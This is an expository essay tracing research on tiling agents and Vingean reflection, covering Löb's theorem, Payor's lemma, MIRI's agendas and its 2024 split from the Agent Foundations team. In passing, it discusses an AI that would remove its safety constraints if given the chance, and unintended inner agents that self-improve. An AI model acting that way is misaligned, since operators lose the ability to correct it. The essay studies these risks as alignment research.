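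The note calls this result "unconditional global tiling", but it still assumes Fine-Grained Fairness, Limited Self-Modification and rewards whose averages stay the same over time. A guarantee about averages also allows infinitely many mistakes. For example, an agent could make a serious error on rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, which is only four errors in the first 1,000 rounds. This may be acceptable for decisions that come up every day, but the guarantee offers little protection to an agent that hands over to a successor once and can't take control back.

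The agent and its modified version must also share a single logical inductor. The note leaves open the case where a successor has its own, and suggests that the two might communicate. This idea comes from work that followed the 2025 theorems. Demski (2025) recalls in *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* that Scott Garrabrant became excited at a conference about using communication between UDT agents to improve the theorems. Demski soon felt that some such proof should work, but did not work it out seriously for some time. In *Coherent Care*, he was still trying to narrow his ideas down to an achievable next theorem.

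### Proving that a proof will exist

Payor (2025) returned to agents that rely on proof. His post *Working through a small tiling result* considers a program that is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program as its successor. Its designer wants it to say yes to the chocolate and to accept many different successors, as long as those successors, and all of their successors in turn, also say yes to the chocolate.

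Suppose we call a program good if this holds for it and for every chain of successors that starts with it. A natural design accepts a successor whenever it finds a proof in T that the successor is good. Such a program can't accept a copy of itself, because proving the copy good would require T to prove that any successor it proves good is in fact good, and Löb's theorem rules that out.

Payor changed the definition. A program now counts as good if it accepts the chocolate and T proves that each successor it accepts is good in this same new sense. The program still accepts only successors that it can prove good. To accept a copy of itself, it has to prove two things:

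- The copy accepts the chocolate, which is clear from its code.
- Whenever the copy accepts a successor, T proves that the successor is good. This is also clear from the code, because the copy accepts a successor only after finding such a proof.

The program can therefore approve its copy without the bridge, and the copy uses the same theory at full strength. The new design also accepts the old design and every successor the old design accepted.

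The drawback is a weaker guarantee. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol all use Payor's design. Ann can prove that Bob accepts the chocolate. But she can prove only that if Bob accepts Carol, there will be a proof in T that Carol accepts the chocolate. To conclude that Carol actually accepts it, Ann would need to know that what T proves is true. An outsider who trusts T can draw this conclusion for the whole line of successors, but Ann can't. She approves Bob because his decisions will come with proofs, even though she can't prove that those proofs are reliable.

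Procrastination isn't a danger in this example, since each program must accept the chocolate itself rather than leave it to a later one. But the method depends on successors that search for proofs in much the same way as their parent. For example, it rejects a program that accepts a successor after proving only that there is a proof that the successor is good. T can't always derive S from "there is a proof that S", so Payor's program can't show that such a program meets its standard. Payor called his solution brittle and said that someone else had suggested the basic idea 13 years earlier.

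One reader objected that the new definition might have many versions, in which case a program would trust exact copies of itself but not programs using another version. The reader later withdrew the objection because, by Löb's theorem, T proves all the versions equivalent.

Another reader asked whether it would help to accept a risk at each generation small enough that the whole line of successors would still have a chance of success close to 1. Payor agreed that a realistic agent might need to settle for high probability, but he thought that whatever works with probabilities could probably also work in logic once researchers found the missing pieces. He also asked why anyone should trust an agent's probabilities about the safety questions that matter. Logical induction was the best answer he knew, but its guarantees hold only in the long run.

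## What the judgments changed in research agendas, 2014 to 2026

In 2014, MIRI named trust in successors as one of six problems it wanted researchers to work on. Ten years later, it parted with the team that studied the problem. The reasons it gave were mostly about how soon smarter-than-human AI might arrive and what governments might do about it. Judgments about reflection itself influenced what individual researchers chose to work on more than they influenced MIRI's decision.

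### The agendas of 2014 and 2016

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, gave the problem its own section under the name Vingean reflection. They thought people might create a superintelligent AI indirectly, by building a less capable system that went on to build it. The outcome would depend on how well the first system reasoned about the second. They compared this with military software. Engineers might use existing verification tools to show that a smart drone obeys its rules of engagement, but an AI acting as general for a whole war would be much harder to check, because it would have to devise strategies nobody foresaw.

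In a footnote, they granted that an agent that reasoned perfectly under logical uncertainty would also reason well about building successors. But they still wanted to check its reasoning about successors separately, because human designers make mistakes and a great deal depended on this step. They also hoped that studying successors would show what a theory of logical uncertainty had to do.

The agenda asks how an agent can gain "very high confidence" in agents that reason in a similar way, so a probabilistic answer would count. But Soares and Fallenstein did not think switching to probabilities was enough. They wrote that many of the obstacles from logic "carry over into early probabilistic logics in a straightforward way".

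This is a rare case of MIRI defending its choice of problems with a judgment about reflection. The evidence was Fallenstein's report that Christiano's 2013 system procrastinates. That was a good reason to keep the problem open, but Armstrong had shown in 2013 that Löb's theorem itself does not carry over for any fixed confidence threshold above zero.

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, set out a second agenda with eight topics, none of them about trust in successors. One topic was how to make a classifier notice that its training examples leave a new case undecided. Another was how to build systems that stop once they have achieved a goal well enough. The agenda was motivated by progress in machine learning, such as programs that had learned to play Atari games and beaten a champion at Go.

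Taylor and colleagues called the first agenda valuable and described the design of highly reliable agents as a separate research programme, so they were not judging the work on reflection. Some of their topics came from conversations with Christiano, who had moved to other safety problems partly because he expected the builders of human-level AI to solve the problem of reflection in the course of building it.

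Work on the first agenda continued, but with a more modest purpose. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein had suggested that an AI might use something like formal verification to check dangerous changes to itself. In September 2016, Soares wrote that building real AI systems out of theorem provers that reason about themselves was "in no way the goal". He said that research on reflection was mainly meant to help people understand how to reason when there isn't time to work out every consequence.

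Ramana Kumar was leading a follow-up to the HOL software, with support from the non-profit Future of Life Institute. Soares hoped the project would encourage people who write verification tools to make those tools suitable for systems that change themselves. Progress was slow because HOL needed more development.

Soares also published an email in which Yudkowsky was sceptical of difficult proofs in general. Yudkowsky expected the methods people would eventually use in a safe AI to have cores simple enough to explain in three paragraphs. If MIRI's current solution to a problem looked hard, he thought its researchers were still "flailing around" in a confusing subject. He did not single out reflection, though many results about it have difficult proofs.

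### Better marks than expected

MIRI did not think its work on successors had stalled. Its *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) compares the progress MIRI had expected in each area with the progress it thought it had made, both rated from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). Logical uncertainty shared a category with naturalized induction, the problem of learning about a world that contains the learner.

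| Year | Vingean reflection, expected | Vingean reflection, achieved | Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction, expected | Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction, achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 2016 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 2017 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2018 | 2 | not yet rated | 3 | not yet rated |

Work on Vingean reflection went much better than expected in 2016 and 2017. MIRI rated itself only 1 in 2016 and 2 in 2017 for error tolerance, which includes making AI systems correctable, and 2 and then 1 for specifying human values.

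MIRI gave these marks to its own work and did not say which results they were based on. It counted research it had not yet written up and gave one large result more weight than many small ones. The self-trust theorem may explain part of the mark of 4 for 2016, but MIRI could have counted it under logical uncertainty instead.

Scott Garrabrant, who had taken over the forecasts from Soares, expected only weak-to-modest progress on Vingean reflection in 2018. The forecasts partly reflected where MIRI planned to direct its researchers' attention, so a low forecast could mean less planned effort as well as less optimism. Garrabrant also stopped treating Vingean reflection as a separate area and grouped it with corrigibility and learning what people value in a new category, robust delegation. MIRI presented this as a change of classification and did not cite a judgment about reflection as the reason.

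### One part of robust delegation

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the thinking behind the new categories. An embedded agent is part of the world it acts on, unlike a person playing a video game. It is smaller than its world and can't hold a complete model of it, so it may need to build a more capable agent. It is also made of parts it can change. Robust delegation is the problem of making sure the more capable agent serves the original agent's goals.

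The original agent has all the power in the sense that it decides what to build, but the successor has it in the sense that it is far more intelligent. Even a successor that wants to help has a difficult task, which Demski and Garrabrant compare to that of an adult trying to help a toddler achieve its goals. The toddler is confused about the world, and an adult could make it seem to want almost anything by asking the right questions. Yudkowsky's 2013 draft avoided this difficulty because its parent and child agents shared a precisely stated goal.

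Vingean reflection remains on the agenda as the problem of trusting a successor without predicting it. A traveller, for example, can plan a route through a new city and trust their later self with the details. Demski and Garrabrant write that a solution has to avoid the Löbian obstacle without running into the procrastination paradox. They describe the obstacle as an inconsistency in agents that trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning. That description is too broad for agents that use probabilities, since a logical inductor defers to its later beliefs without contradicting itself.

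Demski and Garrabrant still wanted tiling results "for more useful decision procedures and under weaker assumptions". The results so far covered only limited ways of making decisions, such as satisficing, which means accepting any option that is good enough. The agent in the 2013 draft satisfices, since it accepts any action it can prove safe. Even the results they wanted would not complete robust delegation, because an agent that builds a separate successor, instead of relying on its own later self, also has to give the successor the right goals.

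They also saw a problem with updateless decision theory. An agent that compares whole policies has more than a billion to consider if there are two possible responses to each of 30 observations. The earlier, less capable agent would have to make this comparison for its more capable later self.

*Embedded Agency* also uses tiling to test other safety proposals. A quantilizer, for example, picks at random from the top few per cent of options, so it rarely chooses an extreme option that looks good only because of an error. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that quantilizers tile, because a quantilizer has no special reason to build another quantilizer.

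### Löb's theorem and the agent's own choices

*Embedded Agency* describes another way Löb's theorem can mislead an agent. Suppose a program can take either $5 or $10. It searches for proofs about what would follow from each choice, and takes the $10 unless it finds a proof that the $5 is better. Let S be the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing".

1. Suppose that T proves S. The program will find the proof and take the $5.
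2. S is then true. The program does get $5, and the claim about the $10 counts as true because its "if" part is false.
3. The program can follow this reasoning, so T proves "if T proves S, then S".
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves S. If the program searches for long enough, it finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant warn that some uncertainty often fails to prevent this mistake. An agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces this choice can still make it within that 95 per cent. Uncertainty about the agent's own actions can also mislead it. For example, an agent might believe it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It would then associate turning right with the other effects of the damage, and always turn left.

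So even an agent that uses probabilities and trusts a successor's beliefs may badly misjudge whether to build it.

### Private research, 2017 to 2020

While Demski and Garrabrant worked on embedded agency, MIRI's main effort shifted to new research directions. MIRI (2017) attributed these to changes in its view of the overall strategic situation and said it would continue its existing agenda alongside them. MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) introduced a post by Soares about the new directions. The post covers "deconfusion", or learning to think clearly about a subject, and MIRI's decision to keep new results private by default.

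Work on tiling continued. In its 2018 fundraising appeal, MIRI described some recent public results as small compared with two forthcoming papers, one of them by Soares on tiling agents. Because MIRI kept its results private by default, outsiders could not check how much progress such remarks reflected.

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". The project sought practical foundations for AI systems that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks. He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* also gives disappointing progress as the reason for scaling back the new directions.

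MIRI was judging its search for another way to build AI, not its research on reflection. The failure of that search does not show that theorems about self-trust are wrong or useless. MIRI also continued to support some public theoretical research. Of that year's work, MIRI (2020) was most interested in Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which describe how an agent and its environment divide up the world, and infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel. Appel had written the 2018 attempt at probabilistic tiling.

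### MIRI parts with its theorists, 2024

MIRI (2024) says it began to retreat from alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and turned towards public awareness and governance in 2023. In January 2024, it wrote that it thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and that policymakers and the public took the danger more seriously than it had expected, especially after the release of ChatGPT. Its first objective was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

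Timelines were an important part of the argument. In late 2023, most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll about when AI would reach roughly human-level general ability, and the median answer was nine years. MIRI also wrote that nobody, itself included, had made much progress on alignment compared with what was needed. That judgment applies equally to the work on reflection and to the rest of the field.

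Yudkowsky and Soares had an even broader reason. They thought people should not try to align superintelligent AI at their present level of ability, and should first find ways to make humans smarter, for example by running human minds on computers. One member of MIRI disagreed in a footnote, saying that research was still what MIRI did best and that it should use its experience with the theory of agents to help governments set safety standards.

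According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the institute was still supporting several technical programmes. In June, MIRI (2024) announced that its Agent Foundations team, which included Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team but had become more pessimistic about whether this kind of work would produce significant results in time. MIRI had considered refocusing the team or making it an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against both.

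Soares and Yudkowsky predicted how quickly the research would pay off. MIRI praised the team's "stellar work" but did not assess any particular result. One reader asked for a retrospective on what the team had achieved. In the same discussion, a member of MIRI explained that the leaders did not have enough hope in this research to keep supporting it, although the member thought it was good that it existed.

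Another reader found the decision odd because MIRI wanted a pause in AI development to gain time, yet was ending its sponsorship of research that could use that time. A third had drafted an open letter against the decision but changed their mind after talking to the team. This reader concluded that the researchers would do better in their own organisation, where they could raise money and set their own agenda, than in one that had lost hope in their work.

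### Tiling as the study of trust

In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" his team and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. Several people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue roughly as before. He made tiling his main research programme and described it as the question of when one intelligence can trust another.

In the discussion, a reader asked whether tiling meant something like making an exact copy. Demski replied that an AI could change almost everything about itself and preserve only the properties that make it safe.

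He also wanted to do more of his work in public. Secret research had left him somewhat burned out, and he thought it went more slowly because it received less feedback.

In late 2024, Demski looked for collaborators through AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme running from January to April 2025. He knew of no other earlier tiling researchers who were still working on the problem. He thought timelines were part of the reason, since the results were very theoretical and far from giving practical advice that wasn't already obvious.

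By then, Demski had lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling. He thought probabilistic results could be strong enough, with solutions that looked less suspicious. He also found it more natural to describe an agent as maximising expected value than as proving each of its actions safe. He wanted to prove safety properties of a whole system, show that they tile under reasonable assumptions, and then see what happens when those assumptions are slightly wrong.

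This change of direction follows more directly from a judgment about reflection than the others do, but in 2024 it was still partly a bet. Eisenstat's limited theorem was the only tiling result Demski mentioned for agents based on logical induction. Demski and two co-authors went further in a paper published in March 2025, but they still had to assume much of the trust they meant to explain.

Demski's new description of tiling also covers people deciding whether to trust an AI. He argued that tiling matters even if nobody plans to let an AI modify itself. If an AI would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its operators are in effect fighting it and must never give it that chance. He also thought that a theory of when people can justifiably trust an AI would give alignment research a precise target.

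Demski admitted that researchers might completely solve tiling for agents with limited computing power and still learn little about this larger question. The models assume that an AI's values are fixed exactly, but people are often unsure what they value, disagree with one another, and may not share the AI's concepts. He hoped to extend the theory to each of these cases, though he called his ideas about differing concepts "murky and speculative".

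One reader suggested starting much smaller, with a program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly. Researchers would change its code slightly so that it plays worse but keeps the same objective. If the weaker program could reason about its own code, it should change itself back into the stronger one. Researchers could try to get this working for a tiny change, then for larger ones.

### Payor's lemma and cooperation

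Demski still thought that reasoning similar to Löb's would be important for cooperation, and he expected cooperation to feature in future tiling results. But he hoped that this reasoning could use a lemma named after James Payor, who wrote the 2025 post on programs that accept chocolate, instead of Löb's theorem.

The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. According to *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, Bárász and colleagues found in 2014 that some programs that can read each other's code will cooperate in a single round without letting others exploit them.

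Suppose each of two programs cooperates if it finds a proof in T that the other will. Let S be the sentence "both cooperate". If T proves S, each program finds the proof it needs, and S is true. T can establish this from their code, so it proves "if T proves S, then S". Löb's theorem then implies that T proves S, and both programs cooperate.

This argument fails if each program instead cooperates when it is more than 90 per cent sure that the other will. Two copies could each be sure, correctly, that the other will defect.

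Payor's lemma starts from a different assumption than Löb's theorem. Let C be the conditional "if T proves S, then S". By Löb's theorem, if T proves C, then T proves S. By Payor's lemma, if T proves "if T proves C, then S", then T proves S.

1. S implies C, because a conditional with a true conclusion is true. T can prove this.
2. T therefore proves that if S is provable, so is C.
3. By assumption, T proves that if C is provable, S is true. Combining this with step 2, T proves that if S is provable, S is true. This is C itself.
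4. Since T has proved C, it also proves that C is provable.
5. By the assumption again, T proves S.

This proof is promising because it doesn't use the third fact about provability, which is where a probabilistic version of Löb's proof breaks down.

We can adapt Payor's lemma by replacing "T proves" inside these sentences with "the reasoner gives a probability above 90 per cent to". Step 2 then only requires the reasoner to give C at least as high a probability as S, because S implies C. Step 4 only requires it to give a high probability to a sentence that T has proved. Neither step needs a margin of error, as long as T can prove that the reasoner meets both requirements. A logical inductor meets them only approximately and in the long run, so the exact argument doesn't apply to it directly.

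Suppose that two copies with the same probabilities each cooperate if they are more than 90 per cent sure of this conditional: "if we are more than 90 per cent sure that we will both cooperate, then we will". By the adapted lemma, T proves that they both cooperate. They can't both be certain of defection, as they could in the earlier case. If they were, and knew it, they would know that the "if" part was false, so they would be sure of the conditional and their rule would make them cooperate.

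The same rule also makes a program easy to exploit. Against an opponent that always defects, the program rules out mutual cooperation. It therefore rules out the "if" part of the conditional, so it accepts the conditional, cooperates and loses. The proof-based version does not have this weakness, because accepting the conditional against such an opponent would require proving that T doesn't prove S, which a consistent T can't do by Gödel's theorem. The lemma supports Demski's hope that probabilistic agents can cooperate more robustly, but a usable design needs another way to recognise opponents that will defect.

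### Must the whole system be able to change?

Another commenter questioned whether researchers should try to solve the problem in its most general form. The Löbian obstacle seemed important for an AI that rewrites itself completely on its way to superintelligence. But this commenter preferred to assume that the top-level learning procedure never changes, though the AI it produces can become very powerful. It might then be easier to prove that the AI will have some desirable property. The commenter thought current deep learning is similar, because developers don't know what algorithm a network has learned, but the network doesn't fully rewrite itself.

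The commenter was thinking of an AI built for a "pivotal act", a single drastic step that would protect the world from dangerous AI systems. Such an AI would need to be powerful, but perhaps not able to redesign itself without limit. Demski did not rule this out, but he was more optimistic about finding safety criteria that many researchers could accept and might be applied to commercial AI, perhaps through regulation.

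His main objection was that a fixed learning procedure can produce agents that nobody intended. If developers don't understand the algorithm a system has learned, they can't rule out that it contains an agent with its own views about self-improvement. He added that showing what the system would become after unlimited training isn't enough, because any interesting system would take too long to get there.

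The commenter replied that a good enough guarantee about the whole system would show that such inner agents were too limited to start improving themselves. That may be so, but then the guarantee has to cover self-modification after all. A fixed top level makes the problem easier only if nothing underneath it can change the system or build a successor outside it.
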